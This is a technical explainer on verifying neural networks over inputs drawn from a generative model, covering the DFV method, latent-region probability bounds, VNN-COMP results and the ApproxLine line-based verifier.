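# Verifying Neural Networks on Inputs Drawn from a Generative Model

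## Why a violation probability needs a model of the inputs

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves across a whole set of inputs, not just the ones that were tested. The oldest kind of result shows that the network never breaks a given rule on that set. Probabilistic verification, a newer line of work, bounds the probability that the network breaks the rule on a random input.

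Both kinds of result depend on which inputs the verifier considers. For a network that reads photographs, almost all possible pixel arrays are static, so a user learns little about failures on photographs from a failure rate over all arrays. One remedy is to put a generative model in front of the network. This model is a second network, trained on real data to turn random numbers into realistic inputs. A verifier then analyses the two networks as one and computes probabilities over the inputs that the generative model produces.

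### Properties, violations and verifiers

A property is a rule that links a network's inputs to its outputs. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) splits it into a precondition, which picks out the inputs of interest, and a condition on the output. The paper's running example is a small network that takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and should never return a negative number. The input (1, 0) produces −5, so it is a violation. We call the network under test f, and the violation set, U, contains every input on which f violates the property.

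Many of the networks that verifiers handle are ReLU networks. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and then applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero. In the example, the input (1, 0) gives the weighted sums 5 and −1, ReLU turns these into 5 and 0, and a last weighted sum gives −5. Because ReLU has two straight pieces, the whole network is piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions and the output within each region is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

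A verifier takes a network and a property and looks for either a proof that no violation exists or a counterexample. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, call a verifier sound if all its proofs and counterexamples are valid, and complete if it settles every case in finite time. Interval arithmetic, which computes lower and upper bounds for each number in the network, layer by layer, is sound but incomplete. If the output range it computes straddles the threshold, the result is inconclusive. Branch and bound, which splits the input region into smaller pieces and tries again on each, can make the method complete.

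### Counting violations

A yes-or-no verdict doesn't show how much of the input space violates a property. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft and a standard benchmark in the field, consists of 45 small networks with five inputs each. One of its properties is that the network should not give its highest score to "clear of conflict" when an intruding aircraft is distant and much slower. The property fails on 34 of the 45 networks, and a conventional verifier returns the same verdict for all 34, whether the violations fill a corner of the input space or half of it.

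Marzari and colleagues therefore compute a violation rate, which is the number of violating inputs divided by the number of inputs that meet the precondition, on a grid as fine as the user likes. For the two-input example with a grid spacing of 0.01, 8,951 of 10,201 points violate the property, a rate of 87.7%. They proved the counting problem #P-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems in the counting class #P. Their exact counter took between three and four hours on networks with two inputs and had not finished after 24 hours on networks with five. They also devised a randomised method, which put the rate for one of the ACAS Xu networks between 2.35% and 5.22% with at least 99% confidence. Such an interval can still be wrong if the sample is unlucky. Boetius and colleagues instead compute sound bounds, which are certain to hold for the mathematical object under analysis.

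Marzari and colleagues interpret a violation rate as the probability of a violation when inputs are drawn uniformly at random from the region that the precondition describes. Every grid point then carries the same weight. Measuring the volume of the violation set instead of counting points also weights every part of the region equally. Uniform weighting is crude but tolerable for ACAS Xu, because the five inputs describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and most combinations correspond to an encounter that could occur, even if some encounters are far more common than others.

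Drawing pixel arrays uniformly would in practice never produce a photograph, so a violation rate computed that way describes only how the network behaves on noise. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, trained a model to estimate the probability of photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, at a size of 64 by 64 greyscale pixels. From its average log probability they estimated that there are about 10^5,180 such images among the 10^9,860 that the pixels allow, or one in 10^4,680. The count depends on a learned model and cannot be exact, but an error of several hundred in the exponent would make no practical difference. *Recomposed realities* (2025) illustrates the same point by printing four photographs beside four images of uniformly random pixels.

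Without a model of the inputs, a verifier can return useless counterexamples. In *VeriFlow*, Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024) used a verifier to check whether a classifier of handwritten digits is always confident when it answers 0 or 9. When the verifier searched the whole input space, it returned images of noise. In *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, Toledo, Shriver and colleagues found the same problem with pictures of clothing, and they argue that such counterexamples are false alarms. They reason that training fits a network to a function that is meaningful only on real data, so the network's behaviour elsewhere is undefined and cannot be a fault. This seems right when the inputs come from a camera that is working normally. It is less convincing when an attacker can choose the pixels, since noise is then among the inputs the network will receive.

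Excluding the noise and weighting the remaining images equally would not work either. Among the test photographs that Guth and colleagues examined, the estimated probability density varied by a factor of about 10^14,000, with small objects on blank backgrounds at the high end and dense textures at the low end. The textured images make up for their low density by being vastly more numerous, so a uniform draw from natural images would almost always produce a dense texture. The calculation therefore needs a probability distribution over inputs, not just a list of admissible ones.

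### Three kinds of generator

An engineer can write down the input distribution when a network has only a few inputs and they are physical quantities. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assumes that Gaussian noise disturbs the input and computes a guaranteed range for the probability that the network behaves safely. Its benchmarks include ACAS Xu and a rocket-landing controller. But nobody has a formula for the distribution of street scenes or faces, and adding Gaussian noise to the pixels of one photograph produces only grainy copies of it.

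A generative model learns an approximation of the input distribution from examples. Its generator, G, is a network that takes a latent vector z and outputs an input for f. The latent vector is a list of random numbers drawn from a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. This suits probabilistic verification methods like that of Li and colleagues, which require a Gaussian input. With G placed in front of f, the combined network receives a Gaussian, however complicated the distribution of the images G produces. This literature uses three families of generator.

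A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of networks. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) describes an encoder that maps inputs to a lower-dimensional latent space and a decoder that produces new inputs from samples of that space. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and also pulls the encoder's output towards a chosen latent distribution, so that samples from that distribution decode into plausible inputs. Verification uses only the decoder, which serves as G. For example, Toledo and colleagues trained VAEs with 512 latent numbers for a drone controller that reads images of 200 by 200 pixels, so a verifier would search 512 dimensions instead of 40,000.

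A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator alongside a discriminator. The discriminator receives a mixture of real and generated inputs and estimates which are real, and the generator is penalised whenever the discriminator correctly classifies its output. The trained generator maps a latent vector z to an input, so the verifier can ignore the discriminator. A plain GAN has no encoder, though, so there is no ready way to find the latent vector for a given photograph. Toledo and colleagues report the general view that GANs produce sharper images than VAEs but capture less of the variety in the data.

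A normalizing flow is an invertible network: every input x comes from exactly one latent vector, and the flow can run in either direction. That makes it possible to compute how densely the generated inputs lie around any given x. If p is the density of the latent distribution, Abu Zaid and colleagues give the density of the output, in the notation used here, as

q(x) = p(G⁻¹(x)) · |det ∂G⁻¹/∂x|.

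The first factor is the density at the latent vector that G maps to x. The determinant corrects for stretching, so where G spreads a small latent volume over twice the space, the density falls by half. Because the formula gives the density of x, a verifier can restrict its search to inputs above a chosen density. The decoder of a VAE or the generator of a GAN supplies no comparable formula. The drawback of a flow is its high-dimensional latent space. An invertible map needs as many latent numbers as there are pixels, so a flow for 64-by-64 greyscale images has a latent space of 4,096 dimensions.

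### What the probability refers to

Whichever family G belongs to, feeding it random latent vectors produces random inputs. Their distribution is the generated distribution, Q. For any set of inputs A, Q(A) is the probability that G(z) lands in A. The model violation probability is then

Q(U) = Pr[G(z) ∈ U],

which is the latent probability of all the vectors z for which f(G(z)) violates the property. The real distribution, P, is the distribution of the inputs that f meets in use, and the real violation probability, P(U), is the chance that one of those violates the property.

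One can ask three questions about violations. The first is whether any latent vector in some bounded region leads to a violation. Toledo and colleagues used existing verifiers to answer this question, which return yes or no, with a counterexample if the answer is yes. The second is how probable a violation is under Q. Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, defined the correctness of a classifier in this way, as the probability that it gives the right answer on a generated image, or 1 − Q(U). Six months later, *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (2020) presented a method for guaranteed bounds on such probabilities. The third is how probable a violation is under P. Users normally want to know this, but no verifier can compute it directly because P is available only as a finite set of examples.

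Measurements by Fijalkow and Gupta suggest how much these numbers can differ. They trained a separate GAN for each handwritten digit, so that every generated image came with its correct label, and estimated correctness by sampling. Their smallest classifier scored 99.79% on the usual test set. It scored 98.89% on images from GANs trained on the standard digits, and 92.82% on images from GANs trained on digits with added rotations, shears and shifts. The same classifier's model violation probability therefore rose from about 0.011 to about 0.072 because Q had changed. Which figure is closer to P(U) depends on how distorted the digits will be when the classifier is used. The definition also assumes that the generated images are realistic. When five people looked at 100 digits from one of the generators, four of the digits were either unrecognizable or misidentified, and a wrong answer on an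 unrecognizable image is hardly a fault in the classifier.

### A small example

Consider a network that adds its two inputs, f(x1, x2) = x1 + x2, and a property that fails when the sum exceeds 3. If inputs are drawn uniformly from the square where both coordinates run from −4 to 4, the violation set is a right-angled triangle with corners (4, 4), (4, −1) and (−1, 4). Its two short sides have length 5, so its area is 12.5 and the violation probability is 12.5/64, or about 0.195. This probability depends a good deal on the choice of square. If the coordinates run from −10 to 10, it is 144.5/400, or about 0.361, although neither the network nor the property has changed.

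Now let z be a single standard normal number and let the generator be G(z) = (z, |z|). The generated inputs all lie on a V-shaped curve in the plane. The curve has no area, so the uniform calculation gave it zero probability. The sum x1 + x2 equals z + |z|, which is 0 for negative z and 2z otherwise, so it exceeds 3 exactly when z > 1.5. So Q(U) = Pr[z > 1.5] ≈ 0.067, roughly a third of the uniform figure for the smaller square.

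A verifier that checks whether any latent vector violates the property would find no violation in the latent region from −1 to 1, where the sum never exceeds 2, but would find one in the region from −3 to 3. P(U) can't be determined in this example until somebody specifies the distribution of the real inputs. If the real inputs lay on the same V but their z had a standard deviation of 1.5, P(U) would be about 0.159, and nobody could tell this from a correct proof that Q(U) is 0.067.

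A verifier that accepts only ReLU networks can handle the absolute value, because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). For any z, one of the two terms is |z| and the other is zero. Similarly, z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z). The generator is therefore a ReLU network with two hidden units, and f only adds its outputs. Applying f to the output of G gives another ReLU network, which has z as its only input and simplifies to 2·ReLU(z). Image generators are seldom this easy to express as ReLU networks. According to *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022), the leading ones typically end in a sigmoid or a hyperbolic tangent, S-shaped functions with no straight pieces, while most verification methods assume a piecewise linear network.

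## Joining the generator to the network under test

A neural network verifier takes one network, a bounded set of inputs and a condition on the output. To use a generator with an existing verifier, an engineer has to express two networks and a latent distribution in that form. In 2021, Toledo and colleagues published a general method for doing this, which they named distribution-based falsification and verification (DFV). DFV changes the network and the property given to the verifier, but not the verifier itself.

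### The construction, step by step

The engineer first trains a generator G on examples of the inputs that f should handle. The examples need no labels, because G only has to learn what the inputs look like. DFV takes the trained generator as given and does not cover how to choose its architecture or training method.

The engineer then connects the output of G to the input of f. This produces the composed network, which computes f(G(z)) and takes only z as input. G must output values in the format that f takes as input. For example, if f takes pixel values between 0 and 1, a decoder can end in a sigmoid, whose output always lies in that range.

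The property needs rewriting too. The original property requires that for every x that meets the precondition, f(x) meets the output condition. The new one requires that for every z in the latent region, if G(z) meets the precondition, then f(G(z)) meets the output condition. The precondition now applies to G(z), a value in the middle of the composed network, but verifiers usually accept constraints only on inputs and outputs. DFV solves this by adding connections that forward G(z) past f unchanged, so that the composed network outputs both G(z) and f(G(z)), and the precondition becomes a constraint on an output. An engineer can skip the forwarding by training a generator that produces only inputs that meet the precondition.

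The network f(x1, x2) = x1 + x2, with the generator G(z) = (z, |z|), shows how forwarding works. Suppose the sum must not exceed 3 whenever x2 is at most 2. The composed network outputs the forwarded inputs z and |z| along with their sum, and the verifier searches for a latent value z with |z| ≤ 2 and z + |z| > 3. Any z with 1.5 < z ≤ 2 violates the property.

Verifiers also need a bounded search space, but a Gaussian latent number can take any value. DFV therefore restricts each latent number to the range from −c to c, where the user chooses c. The latent region is then a cube centred on the origin, with one dimension for each latent number.

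The verifier runs on the composed network and returns a proof, a latent vector that violates the property, or "unknown". If it returns a latent vector, the engineer passes that vector through G to get an ordinary input. In the small example, z = 1.8 becomes the input (1.8, 1.8), whose sum is 3.6.

A counterexample found in this way doesn't depend on the quality of the generator, because anyone can run f on the input and confirm that the property fails. The only open question is whether such an input would ever occur. A proof depends much more on the generator, because it covers only the inputs that G produces from the latent region. Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, explain that if a decoder can't reproduce some kind of variation in the data, the verifier may report that the variation has no effect on f only because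 f never received an image containing it.

Engineers who verify conventional software deal with this problem by using models of the environment that are known to contain either only inputs that can occur, so every counterexample is realistic, or every input that can occur, so a proof covers them all. Toledo and colleagues cite this requirement, but a trained generator satisfies neither version because it can produce impossible inputs and miss possible ones.

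### What the verifier demands of the generator

A generator is usable only if the verifier supports every operation in it and can finish the analysis in a reasonable time. Both conditions were severe in 2021. DFV's main experiment used three verifiers, Neurify, VeriNet and nnenum, and only VeriNet accepted activation functions other than ReLU. To run all three, Toledo and colleagues built a decoder with two latent numbers and a single hidden layer of 24 units, and replaced the sigmoid at its end with

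ReLU(1 − ReLU(0.5 − 0.25x)).

This function is 0 when x is below −2 and 1 when x is above 2. In between, it is a straight line with the same slope as the sigmoid at zero. The two functions differ most at x = −2 and x = 2, where the gap is about 0.12, or about 30 of the 255 steps between black and white in an ordinary greyscale image.

Replacing the decoder's final sigmoid with a straight-line function need not weaken a proof, as long as the engineer treats the modified decoder as the generator from then on. If someone measures the realism of the original decoder but uses the modified one for verification, the measurement and the proof refer to different distributions.

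Normalizing flows pose a similar difficulty. Affine coupling layers, a common building block of flows, scale and shift one part of the input by amounts that depend on another part. Hanspal and Lomuscio report that standard verifiers did not support these layers. They replaced the input-dependent scaling with a fixed vector and the shift with an ordinary linear layer, which made the layers verifiable but no more expressive than a linear layer.

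Size matters because complete verifiers may have to examine two cases for each unstable ReLU unit, meaning a unit whose input can change sign within the latent region. A unit whose input keeps the same sign across the whole region acts as a linear function. According to Hanspal and Lomuscio, the computation most methods need grows exponentially with the number of unstable units. A decoder adds its own unstable units to those of f, and probably adds many when the latent region is wide, since the same units then have to produce everything from boots to dresses.

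Hanspal and Lomuscio keep the decoder out of the proof. They attach an invertible layer that maps the features f computes partway through to a latent space. The verifier starts from a set of latent vectors, runs the added layer backwards to recover the corresponding features, and continues through the remaining layers of f. The decoder only turns counterexamples into images. This shortens the path considerably, but the early layers of f now help to define the specification that f has to meet. Hanspal and Lomuscio reply that those layers and the added one can be regarded as an ordinary encoder. That description is fair, but verification could then miss an error in the early layers, such as giving two different objects the same features. Other researchers have kept a generator in front of f, but trained a small ReLU network to imitate a large GAN.

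### How much latent probability a region holds

A proof over a latent region says nothing about latent vectors outside it, so the user needs to know how likely those are. For a cube the calculation is short. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian, one latent number falls between −c and c with probability 2Φ(c) − 1. The latent numbers are independent, so with d of them the cube holds

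(2Φ(c) − 1)^d.

With c = 3, a single latent number falls within its bounds 99.73% of the time. The chance that all of them do is 99.5% for two latent numbers and 76% for a hundred. In a hundred dimensions, the cube therefore leaves out almost a quarter of the distribution.

Toledo and colleagues instead start from a ball of radius c, which they say contains everything within c standard deviations of the mean. They state that c = 5 covers 99.99994% of the distribution, but this percentage is correct only for a single latent dimension, not for a ball in many dimensions. They then use the cube that encloses the ball, because the verifiers accepted only linear constraints.

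The error comes from the length of a typical latent vector. The squared length of z is the sum of the squares of d Gaussian numbers. Each square averages 1, so the sum tends to be close to d. With 100 latent numbers, the squared length averages 100 with a standard deviation of about 14, and the length itself falls between about 8.6 and 11.4 in 95% of draws. The ball of radius 5 is centred on the most probable point, but a vector inside it must have a squared length below 25, which has a probability of about 10^−15.

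| Latent numbers | Cube, −3 to 3 | Cube, −5 to 5 | Ball of radius 5 | Typical length of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9973 | 0.9999994 | 0.9999994 | below 1 |
| 2 | 0.9946 | 0.9999989 | 0.9999963 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 0.763 | 0.99994 | about 10^−15 | 10 |
| 512 | 0.250 | 0.9997 | below 10^−231 | 22.6 |

In practice, DFV is mostly unaffected because it uses the cube. With c = 5 and 100 latent numbers, the cube holds 99.994% of the distribution, so the share left out is about a hundred times larger than the published figure implies, but still small. Anyone who replaced the cube with the ball, because the ball is tighter and supposedly has the same coverage, would get a proof that covers almost none of the distribution.

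Most of the cube is irrelevant because it lies far from typical latent vectors. In 100 dimensions, the corners of the cube from −5 to 5 are at a distance of 50 from the origin, five times the length of a typical latent vector. The verifier still has to rule out violations there, even though G received no training on such vectors. A counterexample from near a corner may therefore be an artefact, so it is worth checking the length of its latent vector before taking the image seriously. Some later methods define the region by probability density instead.

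The probability outside the region also has to enter any bound on the model violation probability. Writing R for the latent region,

Pr[z ∈ R and G(z) ∈ U] ≤ Q(U) ≤ Pr[z ∈ R and G(z) ∈ U] + Pr[z ∉ R].

The lower bound needs no correction, since violations outside R can only add to the total. For the upper bound, we must assume that every latent vector outside R leads to a violation. Even a proof that R contains no violation therefore shows only that Q(U) ≤ Pr[z ∉ R]. For the cube from −3 to 3, this limit is 0.0054 with two latent dimensions and 0.24 with a hundred.

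The earlier example, in which the sum must not exceed 3 for any input, shows how loose such a bound can be. A verifier can prove that no z between −1.5 and 1.5 violates the property. The probability outside that range is 0.134, so Q(U) ≤ 0.134. This bound is twice the true value of 0.067 because it includes the probability of z below −1.5, where the property also holds but the proof doesn't apply.

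For a standard Gaussian latent distribution, the verifier can cover the region where every latent number lies between −c and c. Gaussian tails are thin, so a modest increase in c removes most of the probability left outside. Leaving out at most one part in a million requires c ≈ 4.9 with one latent number, 5.7 with 100 and 6.0 with 512. The harder part is completing the proof over the wider region. If the latent distribution is uniform on a bounded box, the verifier can cover the whole box and leave nothing out.

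### The DFV experiments

Toledo and colleagues tested DFV with 93 generators. Ninety-one modelled FashionMNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes, and two modelled the camera images of a drone controller called DroNet. The researchers used three verifiers (Neurify, VeriNet and nnenum) and four falsifiers (FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and PGD). Falsifiers search for violations by following the network's gradients, and cannot prove that none exist.

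The FashionMNIST classifier had to satisfy 20 properties about the scores it gives to different classes. Ten of them apply only when a particular class has the highest score. For example, when the classifier identifies an image as a sneaker, the sneaker score must be closer to the sandal score than to the shirt score. The other ten apply to every image, which is odd, since there is no obvious reason why the sneaker and sandal scores should be close when the image shows a dress. The classifier can therefore violate a property without misclassifying the image.

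Each tool tried each property five times, with an hour per attempt, both on the classifier alone and with the 24-unit decoder in front. The latent region was the square from −3 to 3. The appendix by Toledo and colleagues gives the outcomes of the 100 runs per tool:

| Tool | Violations found, classifier alone | Violations found, with decoder | Timeout, error or "unknown", with decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
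| DeepFool | 74 | 56 | 44 |
| BIM | 73 | 53 | 47 |
| FGSM | 71 | 48 | 52 |
| PGD | 85 | 71 | 29 |
| Neurify | 59 | 7 | 93 |
| VeriNet | 49 | 2 | 98 |
| nnenum | 61 | 64 | 36 |

Toledo and colleagues attribute the smaller number of violations to the removal of irrelevant inputs. This is plausible for the falsifiers, but it doesn't explain the results for Neurify and VeriNet, two of the leading verifiers of 2021. Joining a decoder with 24 hidden units to the classifier increased the number of runs that timed out from 40 to 93 for Neurify and from 51 to 98 for VeriNet.

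The most encouraging result came from nnenum, which proved 25 problems with the decoder in place, according to the paper's main text. No verifier had proved any property over the full input space. However, the appendix lists the same 25 runs as "unknown". Because the figure counts runs, it could represent as few as five properties proved five times each. nnenum had also stopped with an error in 39 of its runs on the classifier alone, so its earlier failure to prove these properties doesn't show that they were false without the decoder.

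If the 25 proofs are correct, each shows that Q(U) is at most 0.0054 for a generator with two latent numbers. All the images such a generator can produce lie on a two-dimensional surface in the 784-dimensional space of FashionMNIST images, so they represent very little of the clothing a classifier might be given.

To judge whether the counterexamples were realistic, Toledo and colleagues trained a second, larger VAE with 100 latent dimensions. They encoded and decoded each counterexample 100 times with this VAE and scored it by its average structural similarity to the reconstructions. Structural similarity compares local brightness, contrast and pattern, and equals 1 for identical images. The median score was under 0.1 for counterexamples to the classifier alone and above 0.6 for those found with the decoder. The printed images broadly support the conclusion that using the decoder gives more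 realistic counterexamples, since most of those found with it bear some resemblance to boots, trousers or sandals.

The score is a weak measure of realism beyond that, because it uses one VAE to assess the output of another trained on the same data. VAEs produce smooth, blurry pictures, which a second VAE can easily reproduce. The counterexamples tended to score higher than the median genuine FashionMNIST test image, which is hard to explain if the score measures only realism. Toledo and colleagues acknowledge that other measures could lead to different judgements, and planned studies with human viewers.

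A further experiment with 90 decoders supports the same conclusion. The decoders had 1 to 32 latent numbers, one to four hidden layers and 16 to 256 units per layer. Toledo and colleagues used only PGD to search for violations, having dropped the verifiers after the first experiment because those tools did not scale to the later networks and generators. Decoders with only one or two latent numbers scored slightly higher, which Toledo and colleagues attribute to good images with little variety. Larger latent spaces produced more variety and occasional oddities, such as a sandal that appeared to be printed on a shirt.

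They also varied c for a decoder with eight latent numbers. PGD found 25 violations at c = 0.25 and 95 at c = 1.25. By the formula above, the smaller cube holds about two millionths of the latent distribution and the larger one about 15%. The number of violations a falsifier finds is therefore a poor measure of how probable they are. Each PGD run searches for one violation and reports it if found, however common or rare violations are.

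DroNet, a much larger test, has about 475,000 neurons and uses a camera image to predict a steering angle and the probability of a collision. Its ten properties limit how sharply the drone may turn at each level of predicted risk. For instance, if the predicted probability of a collision is at most 0.1, the steering angle must stay within 5 degrees of straight ahead. PGD was again the only tool used.

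On DroNet alone, PGD found a violation of every property in all five runs. With a VAE generating the network's inputs, it found 28 violations across six properties, and with a GAN it found nine across two. The similarity score was at most 0.11 without a generator and at least 0.42 with one, though that score was again computed with a VAE. The counterexamples from the VAE were blurry, while those from the GAN had sharper lines but fewer recognisable road features. PGD can't prove that a property holds, so the eight properties for which it found no violations with the GAN may still have some.

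### What verifiers handled in 2025 and 2026

The limits on verification tools that shaped DFV's choice of decoder have since eased considerably. An annual competition runs every entered tool on the same benchmarks. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, which handles convolutional layers, transformers, sigmoids and hyperbolic tangents. PyRAT, which came third, also accepts sigmoids, so an engineer using either tool no longer has to replace the sigmoid at the end of a decoder.

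Several of the competition's benchmarks place a generator in front of another network, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for three of them. The hardest joins an image generator to a discriminator that estimates the distance to a vehicle in the generated image. The verifier must determine whether this estimate matches the distance given to the generator. The composed networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters, and some contain vision transformers. α,β-CROWN and a newer tool, Vibecheck, each solved 20 of the 21 problems, with eight proofs and 12 counterexamples. The ReLU-based nnenum, which had produced DFV's proofs, solved one.

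The other two benchmarks leave little room for improvement. Six tools solved all 72 problems in which a generator distorts a handwritten digit before a classifier labels it, and nine solved all 60 problems in which a generator supplies images to a controller for a taxiing aircraft. SobolBox, one of the nine, infers the absence of violations from sampling and optimisation, so its verdicts that a property holds are not proofs. It gave two incorrect answers on the vehicle benchmark.

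Forwarding is also becoming less necessary. The designers of the aircraft benchmark had to add connections that carried the inputs to the output, because the standard format for writing properties couldn't relate inputs to outputs. Ladner and colleagues report that a new version of the format, released in 2026, can describe several networks in one problem and supports a wider range of constraints. In principle, this lets a user state a condition on the generated input directly.

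Many verifiers model networks in exact real arithmetic, but the networks run in finite precision, so rounding can make a counterexample close to the boundary fail on the running network. The 2026 organisers therefore ran every submitted counterexample through fixed reference software. The equivalent check for DFV is to run G and then f on the latent vector, using the same software as the deployed system.

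These successes cover small regions, not the whole latent space of an image generator. The vehicle benchmark has five inputs, one for the distance and four for the surroundings, and each problem confines them to small ranges. The digit benchmark examines a ball of distortions around a single image. By contrast, DFV's problems covered nearly everything its generator could produce, and its DroNet generators had 512 latent variables.

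## Computing probabilities along a line in latent space

A verifier that cannot analyze the whole latent space of a large decoder may still be able to analyze a straight line through it. Lines are useful because people often edit images by interpolation. An encoder turns two images into latent vectors e1 and e2, and a decoder turns points on the line between them into new images. If the originals show the same head facing left and facing right, the images in between should show the head turning.

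In *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, Matthew Mirman, Timon Gehr and Martin Vechev presented ApproxLine, a verifier that computes sound bounds on the share of such a line where a property holds. A later version, *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021), renamed the verifier GenProve.

### Following a line exactly

ApproxLine builds on an exact method called ExactLine, which Sotoudeh and Thakur introduced in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019). ExactLine works on piecewise linear networks. A layer of weighted sums maps a straight segment to another straight segment, so the verifier only has to compute the new endpoints. A ReLU layer bends the segment wherever the input of a neuron changes sign. If that input changes sign from a at one end to b at the other, it reaches zero at a fraction a/(a − b) of the way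 along, and the verifier cuts the segment there. No neuron's input changes sign within a piece, so each piece stays straight, and the verifier repeats the procedure on every piece at the next layer. The resulting chain of segments gives the network's exact output at every point on the original segment.

Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate this with a tiny network that takes a person's age and their income in thousands of dollars, and returns a loan-approval score and an extra premium. Suppose age rises from 20 to 30 while income rises from 30 to 50. The weighted sum for the score goes from −1 to 2, so it crosses zero a third of the way along the line. The weighted sum for the premium goes from 4 to −2, so it crosses zero two thirds of the way along. These two crossings divide the line into three equal segments.

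ApproxLine gives each segment a weight equal to the probability that a point chosen uniformly on the original line falls in it. In the loan example, each weight is 1/3. The approval score is zero on the first segment and positive beyond it, so the probability of a zero score is exactly 1/3. Whenever the verifier cuts a segment, it divides the weight in proportion to the lengths of the pieces, which is valid because a linear map stretches a segment evenly, so a uniformly chosen point remains uniform within it. At the output, the verifier cuts the chain wherever it crosses the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable results, then adds up the weights on the acceptable side to get the probability of an acceptable result.

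An exact analysis can find behaviour that sampling misses. Sotoudeh and Thakur varied the distance of an oncoming aircraft in one of the ACAS Xu networks and found a stretch where the advice changed from "weak left" to "strong left" and back. Their plot from evenly spaced samples didn't show it.

### Why a decoder produces so many segments

Each neuron in a layer can cut a segment at most once, so a layer of d neurons turns one segment into at most d + 1. The next layer can cut each of those again. Sotoudeh and Thakur show that l such layers produce at most on the order of d^l segments. The actual count is much lower because most neurons never change sign along the line. On three classifiers of small colour photographs, lines from a black image to a test image averaged about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 segments, excluding some outliers.

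The problem is worse with decoders. Along any one segment of a decoder's output, every pixel changes at a constant rate, so the images on it are a cross-fade between the two at its ends. A turning head doesn't look like a cross-fade, so the decoder has to approximate it with many short segments, and a better decoder will tend to need more of them. The classifier then divides these segments further. For a large decoder and classifier, storing all the segments can exhaust a graphics card's memory.

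ApproxLine saves memory by replacing some of the segments with boxes, each of which can enclose many neighbouring segments. A box records only a lower and an upper limit for each neuron, together with the total probability of the segments it encloses. This loses information about how the probability is distributed within the box, but all of it still lies inside. ApproxLine then propagates the box through the remaining layers using interval arithmetic, which keeps the bounds sound.

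At the output, let e be the total weight of the segments on the acceptable side. The probability of an acceptable output is then at least

l = e + (weight of the boxes that lie entirely on the acceptable side)

and at most

u = e + (weight of the boxes that lie at least partly on the acceptable side).

The gap between the bounds is therefore the total weight of the boxes that straddle the boundary. A box entirely on one side does not widen the gap, however crude it is. If the acceptable outputs are those that satisfy the property, the violating share of the line is between 1 − u and 1 − l.

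The choice of segments to merge affects precision but not soundness. Before each convolutional layer, ApproxLine finds runs of short segments in any chain with more than 1,000 points, encloses each segment in a box and merges adjacent boxes. The user sets the percentile that defines "short". In the main experiments, the program restarted with coarser settings if it ran out of memory.

### A worked example in two dimensions

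*Robustness Certification of Generative Models* includes an example small enough to check by hand. A decoder maps a latent line to a chain of segments through the points (1, 2), (−1, 3), (−1, 3.5), (1, 4.5) and (3.5, 2), which represent two-pixel images. The four segments have weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. The decoder stretches some parts of the latent line more than others, so the weights are not proportional to the segments' lengths.

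The classifier applies ReLU to both coordinates and then computes two scores, 0.5x1 + 0.5x2 for class 1 and x1 − 0.25x2 for class 2. The verifier has to bound the probability that class 1 wins. The first coordinate changes sign halfway along the first and third segments, so ReLU cuts each of them in two and sets the negative values to zero. That leaves six segments:

| Segment after ReLU | Weight | Share where class 1 wins |
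|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) to (0, 2.5) | 0.1 | 1 |
| (0, 2.5) to (0, 3) | 0.1 | 1 |
| (0, 3) to (0, 3.5) | 0.2 | 1 |
| (0, 3.5) to (0, 4) | 0.1 | 1 |
| (0, 4) to (1, 4.5) | 0.1 | 1 |
| (1, 4.5) to (3.5, 2) | 0.4 | 0.92 |

The first five are short and close together, so ApproxLine replaces them with a box of weight 0.6, in which x1 runs from 0 to 1 and x2 from 2 to 4.5. Interval arithmetic bounds the score for class 1 between 1 and 2.75 and the score for class 2 between −1.125 and 0.5. Class 1 has the higher score everywhere in the box, so all of the box's weight counts towards the lower bound.

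The remaining segment ends at (3.5, 2), where the scores are 2.75 and 3, so class 2 wins there. If the verifier counts a segment only when class 1 wins on all of it, this segment adds nothing and the lower bound is 0.6. The upper bound is 1, since class 1 wins on part of the segment. Cutting the segment where the scores are equal gives much tighter bounds. Class 1 wins on the first 92% of the segment, which adds 0.368. Both bounds become 0.968, so the box loses no precision in this case.

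Merging all six segments would have produced a box with x1 between 0 and 3.5, and the scores would have ranged from 1 to 4 and from −1.125 to 3. Because these ranges overlap, the verifier could conclude only that the probability is between 0 and 1.

### Why convex relaxations fail

Many scalable verifiers enclose all the values a layer can take in one convex shape, such as a box or a zonotope (a box-like shape with slanted sides). A convex shape contains the straight line between any two of its points, so if it contains two images, it also contains their pixel-wise average.

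If one end image shows a head facing left and the other shows the same head facing right, their average is a double exposure with two faint faces. The decoder may never produce anything like it, but the verifier can complete a proof only if the classifier also gives the right answer on this average. A tighter convex relaxation doesn't help, because even the smallest convex shape around the two end images contains their average.

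A single shape is also a poor way to track probability. All of the probability lies somewhere inside it, so the verifier can prove at most that the property always holds or that it never holds. It cannot prove, for example, that the probability is between 0.6 and 0.8. ApproxLine's boxes are also convex, but each encloses only a short stretch of the chain, where the images are nearly alike.

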